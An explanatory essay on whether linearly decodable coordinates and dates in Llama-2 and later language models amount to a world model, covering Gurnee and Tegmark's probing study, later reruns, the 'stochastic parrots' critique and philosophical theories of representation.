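# Do Decodable Coordinates and Dates Show That a Language Model Has a World Model?

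## What did the probes find?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Researchers disagree about what else such a program learns. Some think it builds an internal model of the world that the text describes, while others think it stores only regularities about which words occur together. Emily Bender and her colleagues gave the sceptical view its slogan in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string word forms together based on statistics, without reference to meaning.

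In October 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to extract a map of the world and a timeline of history from the numbers inside a language model. They largely succeeded, and presented their paper, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, the following year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Much of the later argument is about what their result shows.

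### Tokens, layers and activations

The models in the study are transformers, the type of neural network behind most text generators. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often one token, while a rarer name is split into several. The network is trained on one task, repeated over the whole body of text. Given a passage up to some point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that came next more probable. Some of the text contains coordinates and dates, but training favours retaining them only as far as they help the network predict tokens.

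Llama-2 models turn each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest model of the family and 8,192 in the largest. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which takes in information from earlier tokens, processes it, and adds the result to the vector. The vector after a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. Gurnee and Tegmark fed in the name of a place, a person or a work and saved the activation of the name's last token at every layer. The choice of token matters because information flows only forward through the text, so at the "Los" of "Los Angeles" the network has not yet received the rest of the name.

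### The probe and its two scores

A probe is a small statistical model that a researcher fits to the activations once the language model's own training is over. The language model itself stays fixed. A linear probe is the plainest version. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the products, and the sum is its estimate of, say, latitude. All the skill lies in the choice of weights, which Gurnee and Tegmark made by ridge regression, a standard method:

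$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \; \lVert Y - AW \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_2^2 = (A^{T}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{T}Y$$

Here *A* is a table with one row for each name and one column for each number in the activation. *Y* holds the true answers, either latitudes and longitudes or dates, and *W* holds the probe's weights. The first term is the sum of the squared gaps between the true answers and the probe's estimates. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could fit chance patterns in the training names and then fail on other names. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each of several values, they predicted each training name's answer with a probe fitted to all the other training names, and they kept the value that gave the best predictions.

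The probe then has to work on names that played no part in the fitting. If it does, the property is linearly decodable from the activations. Two scores express how well it works. The more familiar is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect probe has an R² of 1. A probe that gives the average value for every name scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. A probe with a high R² can still make large errors. An R² of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained, so the typical error (the root mean squared error) is almost a third of the standard deviation of the quantity measured, and the standard deviation of longitude over the whole world is large.

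Gurnee and Tegmark also used a score that accounts for how crowded a region is, since an error of 500 kilometres matters far more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. A place's proximity error is the fraction of all entities whose predicted points are closer to its true location than its own predicted point is. If 7 per cent of the predicted points are closer to the real Paris than the prediction for Paris is, the proximity error for Paris is 0.07. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 0.5.

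### Six lists of names

The study covered three lists of places and three of things with dates, each at a different scale. The world list came from DBpedia, a database that volunteers extract from Wikipedia, and it mixes towns, natural features and structures such as buildings and railway lines. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped any place whose Wikipedia article had drawn fewer than 5,000 views in three years, reasoning that it would hardly appear in a language model's training data. The United States list adds colleges, counties, cities and postal codes. The New York list comes from the city government's register of sites such as schools, churches, bridges and public housing. The list of historical figures covers people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, up to 350 of the best known for each decade, and the target is the year of death. The entertainment list has the release dates of songs, films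 and books from 1950 to 2020, and the last list has *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020 with their publication dates.

Gurnee and Tegmark took steps to keep the probes from succeeding through shortcuts. About a quarter of the world names ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They reworded these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not be working from the token of a state's name. They kept buildings in the same New York complex together in either the fitting data or the test data, and did the same with works by the same artist or author. They also listed remaining weaknesses. The names come from English Wikipedia and so lean towards the English-speaking world, and the United Kingdom has many more railway stations in the data than any other country.

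They ran the names through two families of openly available models from 2023. Meta's Llama-2 models have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the Pythia research models have between 160 million and 6.9 billion. The table gives R² on unseen names for probes placed 60 per cent of the way through the Llama-2 models' layers. The last column gives the largest model's proximity error on unseen names, averaged over countries, states, boroughs, centuries, decades or years, depending on the list.

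| List | Names | R², 7B | R², 13B | R², 70B | Proximity error, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.071 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.121 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.262 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.115 |
| Entertainment | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.182 |

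On every list, accuracy rose with model size, and it rose smoothly through the first half of the layers before levelling off. Pythia models did markedly worse than Llama-2 models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected this was because Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on two trillion, though they did not test this separately. A more flexible, nonlinear probe was barely more accurate than the linear one.

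The probes clearly failed on New York. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed this to the obscurity of most of the entries. The 70-billion-parameter model did better there than the smaller models, which they took as a hint that still larger models might form detailed maps of single cities, but its R² of 0.359 is weak support for that.

Gurnee and Tegmark also varied the text in front of the name. In the basic condition, the name followed only a marker for the beginning of the text. Asking for the latitude and longitude made little or no difference, and neither did a hint that the place was in New York, so the model seems to call up a place's location without being asked for it. They had expected this, because a network that must be ready for any continuation benefits from making the likely facts about a name available as soon as the name is complete. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name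 lowered accuracy by more than they had expected. Writing the name in capitals also lowered accuracy, probably because it disrupts the way the early layers assemble a name from its tokens. The only notable gain came with headlines, when they added a full stop after the last word and probed there.

### Reruns and newer models

Later papers closely reproduced the original scores on the original models. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, extracted fresh activations for the world places and the historical figures while testing how much simple word statistics can do. The new probes scored 0.87 on places and 0.78 on figures for Llama-2-7b, compared with the published 0.88 and 0.79. For Pythia-2.8b, they scored 0.74 and 0.70. Garg (2026) reran the New York probe on Llama-2-7b in *How High Is 0.6?*, which examines what probe scores mean when a name's spelling partly reveals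 the answer. The rerun scored 0.218, compared with the original 0.219.

Barenholtz also reported the errors in kilometres and years. Half of the Llama-2-7b predictions for places fell within about 760 kilometres of the correct location, a distance greater than that from Paris to Munich. For year of death, the median error was 95 years, on a scale of nearly 2,800 years. The probes recover a recognisable world map and order of centuries, but much less precisely than an atlas or a biographical dictionary.

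Evidence on later models is patchier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of all six lists on a model from 2025 or 2026. The widest check is *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), which probed 17 openly available models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, including Qwen3 models from 2025. The models ranged from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Wu, Zhao and Chen gave each model the phrase "The city of" followed by a name, and fitted ridge probes to the last activation. Latitude and longitude were decodable in all 17 models, with R² between 0.43 and 0.68. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, R² dropped to about zero, so the probe's flexibility does not explain the result.

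These scores are well below 0.911, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues used only 45 cities, so each round of five-fold cross-validation had 36 for fitting a probe, while the original figures came from tens of thousands of names. The small sample may also be why the scores show no gain from model size. Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, while Qwen2.5-72B, more than a hundred times larger, scored 0.58 and 0.45. The study does show that geography can be read out linearly from models other than Llama-2. It did not cover dates.

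There is less evidence on dates. *Concept Incongruence* (2025) studies how models handle time when they role-play a dead person. Its probes on Llama and Gemma models captured the broad order of events, but within five-year spans the rank correlation between predicted and true dates fell below 0.3. This is consistent with the century-sized errors that Barenholtz measured for historical figures, although the questions and models were different.

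Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, probed for positions in the sky in the largest and most recent models to have had a comparable test. They put each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 short prompts about what lies near it at night, such as "the closest constellation to X is". They ran the prompts through seven models of 32 to 235 billion parameters, including Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.5-Air and gpt-oss-120b, and predicted each object's position using a linear map fitted to all the other objects. In six of the seven models, the best R² was between 0.65 and 0.85, and the lowest median error was between 12 and 21 degrees, which is about the radius of a typical constellation or somewhat more.

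In this case the wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. With general prompts such as "the temperature of X is", the signal nearly disappeared from the eight directions along which the activations varied most, and it was weak even in the top 32. Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2023 that asking for the location made no difference, but the two studies were designed differently. Berdnikov and Liokumovich read the activation at the end of the whole prompt, where the network is already predicting the next word, while Gurnee and Tegmark read it at the end of the name. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also confined the probe to those top directions, so it could have missed a faint but decodable signal elsewhere in the activation.

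In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), Chu, Wang and colleagues studied still newer models, namely gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. They looked for spatial order in the activations only after training the models further on descriptions of places in Los Angeles and London, so their findings concern what a model can be taught about a city rather than what it learns from next-token training alone. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) keeps to the older setting, applying a new kind of probe to Llama-2-7b and two of the 2023 lists.

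Of the seven models in the sky study, gpt-oss-120b had activations that gave a much poorer sky map than the others did. Yet when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it directly for the coordinates of the objects, it placed over 70 per cent of them to within one degree. A poor probe result at one point in a network therefore evidently doesn't show that the network lacks the ability. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, since the probe's weights are fitted to true coordinates supplied by a researcher and are not part of the language model. Gurnee and Tegmark caution that good predictions on unseen names show that the information is linearly decodable, but "this does not imply that the model actually uses these representations". They add that a probe might be combining simpler features, and that the model might use those features rather than the latitude or date the probe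 computes from them.

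## What does each side claim?

Most of the public argument over Gurnee and Tegmark's paper was about whether its result disproved a view of language models, rather than about the accuracy of the probes. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had set out that view with several co-authors in 2020 and 2021.

### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only to predict text has no way to learn what the text means. (NLU is short for natural language understanding.) Their argument rests on two definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes, or the movements of a speaker's tongue. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as

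$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to achieve. Each member of *M* is a pair (*e*, *i*), and to understand an expression *e* is to recover the intent *i* behind it. A language model's training data contains a great many examples of *e* and none of *i*. Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of such data gives the model enough to learn the pairing from.

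They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only repeat something B used to write, such as "Cool idea, great job!", and A may well accept it. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send, because it has never connected the words with actual sticks or bears.

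Bender and Koller accept that a system trained only to predict text learns something. They cite evidence that the models of the time captured subject–verb agreement, word classes and similarity between words. They grant that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, had probably learned something about meaning, "a potentially useful, but incomplete, reflection" of it. Their thesis covers only systems that learn from text prediction alone, and they allow that text paired with photographs could teach a system some aspects of meaning. Llama-2 and Pythia were trained without photographs, so the thesis applies to them in full.

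Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" a year later in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of ever larger models, including the prejudices that models absorb from web text. In one passage, they explain that people find machine-written text coherent because readers habitually look for an intention behind words and supply one where none exists. They call the model a parrot because, on their account, it only combines word forms according to their probabilities.

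In the same passage they deny that the generated text is based on communicative intent, a model of the reader's state of mind or "any model of the world". Their reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a reason to doubt that the model has intentions towards a reader, but hardly a reason to doubt that it stores where Vienna is. They offer no separate argument in that passage about models of the world.

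Bender has kept to this position. In lecture slides, Bender (2024) suggests that "corpus model" would be a better name than "language model", since such a system models the distribution of word forms in text. She adds that this distribution gives a clue to similarity of meaning but "nothing like understanding". In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender (2026) describes the title phrase as one of her several attempts, along with "synthetic text extruding machine", to make vivid what language models do when people use them to produce text.

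### From "literal world models" to "basic ingredients"

Tegmark announced the paper on X in October 2023, writing that language models aren't "mere stochastic parrots" and that Llama-2 "contains a detailed model of the world, quite literally!" In his own thread, Gurnee described finding "a literal map of the world" inside the activations.

In the abstract of their paper's first version, Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that language models might learn either "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or "a coherent model of the data generating process", which they equated with a world model. They concluded that the models learn "literal world models".

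The version that ICLR published in 2024 is more cautious. In the abstract, Gurnee and Tegmark now contrast superficial statistics with "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world". They conclude that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model", and add that more investigation is needed. In the introduction, they say that representations of space and time "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right". Such a model would also have to represent how things change and what causes what.

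A model of the process that generates text would have to cover much more than geography, including the people who write, their reasons for writing, and the events they write about. The positions of cities are a small, static part of that process. The revised paper still contains traces of the bolder claim. The caption of its opening figure refers to the "spatial and temporal world models" of Llama-2-70b, and its introduction describes a world model as a compact, coherent and interpretable model of the process behind the training data. Probes for latitude and year of death do not establish a world model of that kind, and the revised abstract no longer claims that they do.

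Gurnee and Tegmark's introduction is slightly misleading about the opposing view. It cites Bender and Koller for the hypothesis that language models learn "a massive collection of correlations" and lack any coherent model or understanding of the process that generated the data. Bender and Koller do deny that language models understand, but their thesis is about the link between expressions and communicative intents, and it is compatible with a good deal of structure inside the network.

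### What the critics replied

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, responded in his newsletter soon after the paper appeared. He had little doubt about the results but rejected the step from correlation to representation. He wrote that correlating the positions of cities with what people write about them is "no substitute for a map". He pointed to the paper's own world map, which shows dozens of cities in the Atlantic, far off the east coast of the United States.

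Marcus added that the finding was not new, since researchers had recovered rough geography from text by simpler methods in 2009 and 2017. Dallas and Austin appear together in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes, so counting words can show which cities are near each other. He doubted that language models did this any better than the older techniques. His argument has some force even if they do. If word counts alone yield a rough map, finding one in Llama-2 does not by itself show that the model has learned anything more.

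He also printed an email from Ernest Davis, a computer scientist and his co-author on the 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. Davis asked whether the rest of the network uses the coordinates. He suggested asking the language model for the distance between a city that the probe places in the Atlantic and one that it places correctly. If the model works from those coordinates, its answer should be wrong in a predictable way. Davis bet "very long odds" against such errors and took their expected absence, which was then only a prediction, as evidence that the model does not use the map. He also argued that an approximate value for a feature may be no good for inference, for example when the question is whether Newark is off the coast of the United States.

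The misplaced cities are weaker evidence than either critic suggests, because the points on the map are the probe's estimates. When a regression has only vague information about a name, it tends to pull its estimate towards the average of its training data. For an American city in a worldwide list, that average lies to the east, so the probe is likely to place some American cities in the sea even if nothing in the network puts them there. Davis also complains that the supposed world model treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees and cannot join the two ends. But Gurnee and Tegmark chose that scale for the probe, which would have to flatten the layout even if the activations arranged places on a globe.

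Marcus wanted a model that could be used for unplanned purposes, such as navigation or guiding a robot. He doubted that a language model understands what a map is well enough to read one of an invented continent and work out whether a traveller between two kingdoms must cross a third territory. He also conjectured that if a player stopped a chess game with ChatGPT after 37 moves, the program could not reliably report how many white bishops remained. That was a guess about the ChatGPT of 2023 and is no guide to current systems, but it makes his standard clear.

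Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued that a system needs more than a quantity that correlates with the world to have a world model. He used a joke that Marcus reproduced. The number of pages Google finds for a phrase can track a physical fact, because people's writing partly reflects the world, but nobody seriously concludes that Google Search has a model of physics. The comparison is imperfect because a hit count is a number for a human reader, whereas the next layer of the network works from an activation. The information in an activation is therefore at least available to the system, though Davis was asking whether the system uses it.

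Bender replied on social media that being able to overlay the points on a map does not make them a world model in the sense relevant to understanding language. She attributed the clustering of places on the same continent to which words occur near one another in text, and was more struck by how sparse the data from the Global South were.

### Three claims that share a name

These exchanges are hard to follow partly because people use "parrot" to make several different accusations. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, groups the word with the charges that language models merely match patterns, rephrase material from the web or retrieve answers from a giant look-up table. The word covers at least three separate claims: that the models store only surface statistics about words, that they lack any reference to meaning, and that they cannot generalise beyond their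 training text.

Gurnee and Tegmark set out to test the claim about surface statistics. A place name's spelling gives at most a hint of where the place is, yet a probe can usually put it in the right part of the world from the activation at the name's last token. Llama-2 has evidently learned more than which strings tend to follow which. However, it is hard to find anyone in the dispute who denied this. Marcus accepts that word statistics carry geographical information, and Bender and Koller accept that they carry information about similarity of meaning. The result would challenge these sceptics' position only if the activations contained more geography than counts of neighbouring words can supply, or geography in a more usable form.

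Gurnee and Tegmark's hypothesis differs most from the sceptics' view on the form the information takes in the network. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that a network under pressure to compress its training data may replace a mass of correlations with something compact and coherent. A high R² does not distinguish the two views, because a probe could score well both on a network that arranges all places in one shared space and on one that has stored a location separately for each name.

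The probes settle little about whether a language model grasps meaning, because the answer depends on what meaning is. Suppose that the octopus has overheard years of messages about which beach lies north of which hill, and that it might have worked out the layout of both islands so well that a researcher could read a map off its nervous system. Bender and Koller could still maintain that it does not know what a beach is and has no access to what A wants when she mentions one. The researcher supplies the link between the octopus's map and the real islands, much as Gurnee and Tegmark supplied the true latitudes and longitudes that turned activations into points on the Earth.

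People who reject Bender and Koller's definition can reach a different verdict from the same evidence. One writer in Startwords, a digital humanities journal from Princeton, accepts that a model merely stitches together sequences of words but denies that this deprives the text of meaning, since historians constantly find meaning in nursery rhymes, ruins and political trends that never had a single author with a clear purpose. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) look instead at how words connect to things. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes a language model's activations, so a causal chain connects the animals to the activations. They also give the example of a barometer, which represents a coming storm although its reading neither causes the storm nor results from it, since a drop in air pressure causes both. If an indirect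 connection like this is enough for reference, the probes become relevant, because they show that the activation at "Paris" carries information about Paris.

Tegmark's post most directly contradicts the 2021 statement that no model of the world lies behind the text a language model generates. That statement is about how the network produces its words, which probe scores don't show. Testing it requires changing the stored location or date and seeing whether the text changes to match. Gurnee and Tegmark made only a basic attempt at this, with individual neurons.

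The probe results are least relevant to whether language models can generalise. The probes succeeded on names they had not been trained on, but nearly all of those names had presumably appeared in Llama-2's training data. A network that had memorised a location for every name and could do nothing else with it would pass the same test. Marcus's complaint was that systems built on correlation cannot be relied on with novel questions. Testing that requires novel questions, such as one about a distance that no text states.

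### Two later verdicts

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, took the sceptical side in February 2025, writing in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that claims of emergent abstract world models in language models were "not yet supported by strong evidence". Her main case was Othello-GPT, a small transformer that researchers trained on 20 million sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. The first probes to recover the board position were nonlinear, and they did not convince her because a flexible enough probe could work out the position itself from a record of the moves. She reconsidered when Neel Nanda and collaborators recovered the position with linear probes, at 99.5 per cent accuracy, and showed that altering the encoded position changed the predicted moves to match, a result that she and some colleagues tried and failed to disprove.

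She still hesitated to call it a world model in her sense, which must be abstract and easy to use as well as causal. A later analysis suggested that Othello-GPT tracks the board with many narrow rules, such as one that updates three particular squares after a move to A4 if two of them are occupied. She compared this "bag of heuristics" to Ptolemy's epicycles. It gives mostly accurate answers, but is hard to query and would not carry over to a ten-by-ten board. More accurate coordinates from Llama-2 would not have satisfied her either, since the successful intervention on Othello-GPT was stronger evidence than a probe score and she still had doubts.

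Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the parrot objection fails. As they understand it, the objection is that a language model's internal states do not have the function of representing the world, because the model learns only to predict the next word. The most persuasive of their four replies is that representing the world may be a good way to predict words. A model with some grasp of physics will be better at continuing a physics textbook, so training on prediction can favour that grasp. By the same reasoning, a model that has stored where towns are will be better at continuing a travel guide. We therefore cannot infer from the training task that a model does not represent the world, though this reply does not show that any particular model has acquired a map.

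They also object that human learning relies heavily on statistical patterns, so the parrot argument would count against human understanding as well. Bender and Koller had already addressed a similar objection in 2020. They cite an experiment in which infants from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds through brief contact with a speaker, but not from television or radio. They also cite studies in which toddlers learned words best when an adult named what the child was already attending to. Their thesis is about learners that, unlike human children, receive only text.

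Another reply is that language models have abilities nobody trained them for, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. This is good evidence against the claim that they cannot generalise, but it has little to do with communicative intent.

The last of the four replies draws on research into the insides of networks, and the places and dates in Llama-2 are among its main evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein describe them as "compelling evidence" of coherent representations, and think the clear organisation of the plotted points suggests something beyond "mere statistical associations". Marcus noticed cities in the ocean on the same plot. The plot can't settle the disagreement, because Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the probe to produce that arrangement, and the plot doesn't show how much of it was already in the activations.

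Goldstein and Levinstein are more careful about memorisation. They believe that language models do more than memorise, but their two leading examples are small special-purpose networks that don't involve places or dates. One first memorised answers in modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and later found a general method. The other, Othello-GPT, did equally well on the quarter of possible games left out of its training. Goldstein and Levinstein also say that how much memorisation matters depends on what representation requires. If carrying information is enough, memorisation is "perfectly compatible" with representation, and a network that stored a separate location for every name would represent the world's geography. If representation requires a robust model that supports reasoning, such a network might not represent it.

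## What does it take to represent the world, and what does it take to model it?

Decodable coordinates and dates satisfy some definitions of "representation" and "world model" but not others. The weakest definitions require only that something inside a system varies with something outside it, while the strongest require a simulation that the system can run forward and alter. People who argue about language models often don't state their definitions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

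### Carrying information

A representation is an internal state that stands in for something else, as a dot on a map stands in for a town. Goldstein and Levinstein survey five conditions philosophers have placed on representation. The least demanding is that the state carries information about the thing it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. Philosophers disagree about how reliable the connection must be. Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is true only if, given suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain. Others require only that the state makes it more probable.

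Llama-2 does badly on exact locations by Dretske's standard. The probe's errors often run to hundreds of kilometres, so the probe gives no reason to think that the activation at "Vienna" makes any precise location certain. But that activation makes a place in central Europe far more likely than one in Peru, so Llama-2 does well by the probabilistic standard.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, adopts the probabilistic standard and makes it exact with mutual information:

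$$I(R, z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R)$$

Here *R* is the internal state and *z* is the feature, for example a place's latitude. *H*(*z*) is the entropy of *z*, the average surprise in learning its value, and *H*(*z* | *R*) is the average surprise that remains once *R* is known. The condition holds whenever *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z* | *R*) is above zero. If latitudes and the probe's errors both followed bell curves, an R² of 0.911 would correspond to a difference of roughly 1.7 bits, about as much information as learning which of three or four equally likely bands a place lies in.

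Llama-2 carries information about places and dates, but that isn't enough to show that it represents them. Yetman notes that mutual information is symmetric, so the positions of cities carry as much information about Llama-2's activations as the activations carry about those positions. Yet the positions of cities don't represent Llama-2's activations.

It can also be unclear what the information is about. Yetman discusses an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann fitted probes to the activations of an early Llama model to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were between 72 and 97 per cent accurate. They did far worse on negated versions of the same statements, some of them below chance, so they had probably found something that was merely correlated with truth in the original lists. A probe for longitude might likewise rely on something correlated with longitude, such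 as the country a place is in. Yetman replies that information about a correlated feature is still indirect information about the feature of interest. On this view, the activations still meet the condition for places, but so would those of a network that stored only the country.

### A match that the system exploits

Structural theories of representation add that the relations among internal states must mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a paper map mirror distances on the ground. Coordinates fit this condition well, at least along the directions that a linear probe picks out. The probe applies the same weights to every name, so if it works on unseen names, the difference between the activations at "Oslo" and "Rome" along its latitude direction roughly matches the cities' difference in latitude.

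Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that structure is enough for representation, because different sets of things can have the same structure. Outside the polar regions, a direction in the activations that orders cities from south to north also orders them by the length of the day on 21 June. The order alone does not determine whether the network represents latitude or day length.

The matches a researcher finds may also play no part in what the network does. Li and colleagues point out that linear functions become powerful when activations have thousands of dimensions. One of these functions may well pick out a simple aspect of the world that the later layers ignore. Yetman makes the same point with a printed map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Its owner doesn't use the information about the ink, so the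 map does not represent the ink.

This is why philosophers of structural representation require a system to exploit the match. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, without claiming that all four are necessary:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour that relates to the feature.
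- The state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

A traveller who can use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk fails the exploitation condition, even if the map is perfectly accurate. Behaviour counts as robust if it would survive small changes in circumstances, including changes that never happen.

In his 2018 book, the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that correct representations explain why behaviour succeeds and incorrect ones explain why it fails. Yetman thinks this requirement is too strict. Someone who always holds the compass the wrong way round will get lost with an accurate map, but still has a map. Someone else may drive across Toronto without trouble using a map that shows only the motorways correctly. If Yetman is right, a language model's wrong answers about distances would not prove that it lacks a representation of where places are.

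Yetman takes a successful simple probe as enough for the first two conditions. He argues that if a child can follow the clues in a scavenger hunt, an adult surely can. Similarly, a transformer's later layers can do what a linear probe does, because they begin by taking weighted sums of the activation. This shows that a later layer could compute latitude with the right weights, but not that it has those weights. Elsewhere in the paper, Yetman sets a higher standard, suggesting that to learn whether information is exploitable, researchers will probably have to alter the state and see whether behaviour changes to match. By that standard, the probes leave the second condition open, and they leave the last two open regardless of the standard.

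Yetman also stays neutral on whether language models represent features of the world or only features of text. The conditions would apply equally well to a network that represented which place names tend to occur together but not the distances between the places.

### Causal effect, selection and reasoning

The other three conditions in Goldstein and Levinstein's survey concern what a state does and how it arose. Jerry Fodor required that a representation have causal powers. Mitchell's early worry about Othello-GPT, that the probe might have worked out the board by itself, is weaker for places. The probe has no stored location for a name outside its fitting data, so at least some of the information must come from Llama-2. But Llama-2 might still not use that information.

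Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing the activation. Goldstein and Levinstein give the prompt "I ate these", after which a language model should prefer "apples" to "apple". If a researcher edits the apparent representation of grammatical number from plural to singular and the preference reverses, the model was using that representation. For geography, a researcher could shift the activation at "Lyon" in the direction that decodes as north and see whether the model's answers about Lyon's neighbours change accordingly. Gurnee and Tegmark intervened only on single neurons.

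According to the theories that Goldstein and Levinstein group under teleosemantics, a state must have a history of selection to represent something. A toad's visual state represents small, dark, moving objects because toads with that state caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a network is similar enough to natural selection, since it retains weights that reduce prediction error. They do not think it matters that training adjusts the weights in a chosen direction while mutation is random. The argument is plausible for training in general, but applying it to coordinates requires showing that information about location itself reduced the error, rather than merely accompanying something else that did. To test this, a researcher would have to remove the location information and see whether predictions became worse.

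The most demanding of the five conditions also comes from Fodor. A representation must affect behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. For example, a system that represents Oslo as north of Rome and Rome as north of Tunis should behave as if Oslo is north of Tunis. Goldstein and Levinstein present Gurnee and Tegmark's results as evidence for this condition, stressing that Llama-2 encodes cities and landmarks in the same way, that changes in the prompt have little effect, and that individual neurons track space and time. But those findings concern how consistently the network stores locations and dates, and do not show that it combines two of them to draw a conclusion.

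Some of their other evidence under the same heading is closer to reasoning. Musker and Pavlick asked GPT-4 whether an object in a short story counted as, say, a mop, varying why the object was made, its physical form and how someone used it. GPT-4's judgements depended on these factors much as people's do. However, the test covered only GPT-4's answers and did not involve geography. As counterevidence, Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which a language model handles "A is B" but fails on "B is A". They also say that the five conditions come in degrees and that even a Roomba vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them.

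### A diagram for "world model"

Li and colleagues use a robot vacuum cleaner to introduce a definition of "world model" that experiments can test. They divide the process into parts connected by functions. The table lists the parts for the vacuum cleaner and shows how the same diagram applies to place names in Llama-2.

| Part of the diagram | Robot vacuum cleaner | Place names in Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
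| World, *W* | A living room | The Earth and its places |
| Observation, *α* | A camera | People writing about places |
| Input, *X* | The camera image | The tokens of a name |
| Activation, *Z* | Numbers inside the control network | The activation at the last token |
| Readout, *g* | A simple function of those numbers | The linear probe |
| Modelled state, *M* | The robot's position on a floor plan | Latitude and longitude |
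| Output, *Y* | Signals to the motors | Probabilities for the next token |

The network has two stages. The function *f*₁ turns the input into the activation, and *f*₂ turns the activation into the output. There are then two routes from the world to the modelled state. One passes through the observation, the first stage of the network and the readout. The other is a direct function, φ₁, that a person can understand, such as finding a place in an atlas and writing down its coordinates. The activation contains a world model if both routes give the same result:

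$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

The small circles mean "apply the function on the right first". Li and colleagues require φ₁ and *g* to be simple, because otherwise anyone could choose an arbitrary *g* and call its output a model of something. They also accept approximate matches, because trained networks are rarely exact. A partial match is then evidence of a world model that explains only part of the network's behaviour.

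By this basic definition, Llama-2 contains an approximate world model of places and dates, though the definition fits a little awkwardly. The vacuum cleaner's camera shows the room as it is now, so the modelled state changes with the input. Llama-2 receives only a name, and the location comes from parameters learned in training. The diagram does not distinguish between a network that works out a state from its input and one that recalls a fixed fact.

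Li and colleagues think the basic definition lets in too many trivial cases, so they add further tests. They count a world model as *learned* only if no equally simple function of the input gives the same result. Otherwise the model was already in the data and the network has only kept it. In one of their examples, from the study of dynamical systems, a long enough series of single measurements can contain the full state of the system that produced it. Finding that state inside a network that has read the series is therefore weaker evidence of a learned model than it may seem.

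Li and colleagues' other example is that counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of many facts, from gender to geography. They mention Gurnee and Tegmark here and write that "more work would be needed" to conclude that Llama-2 has a learned world model of space and time.

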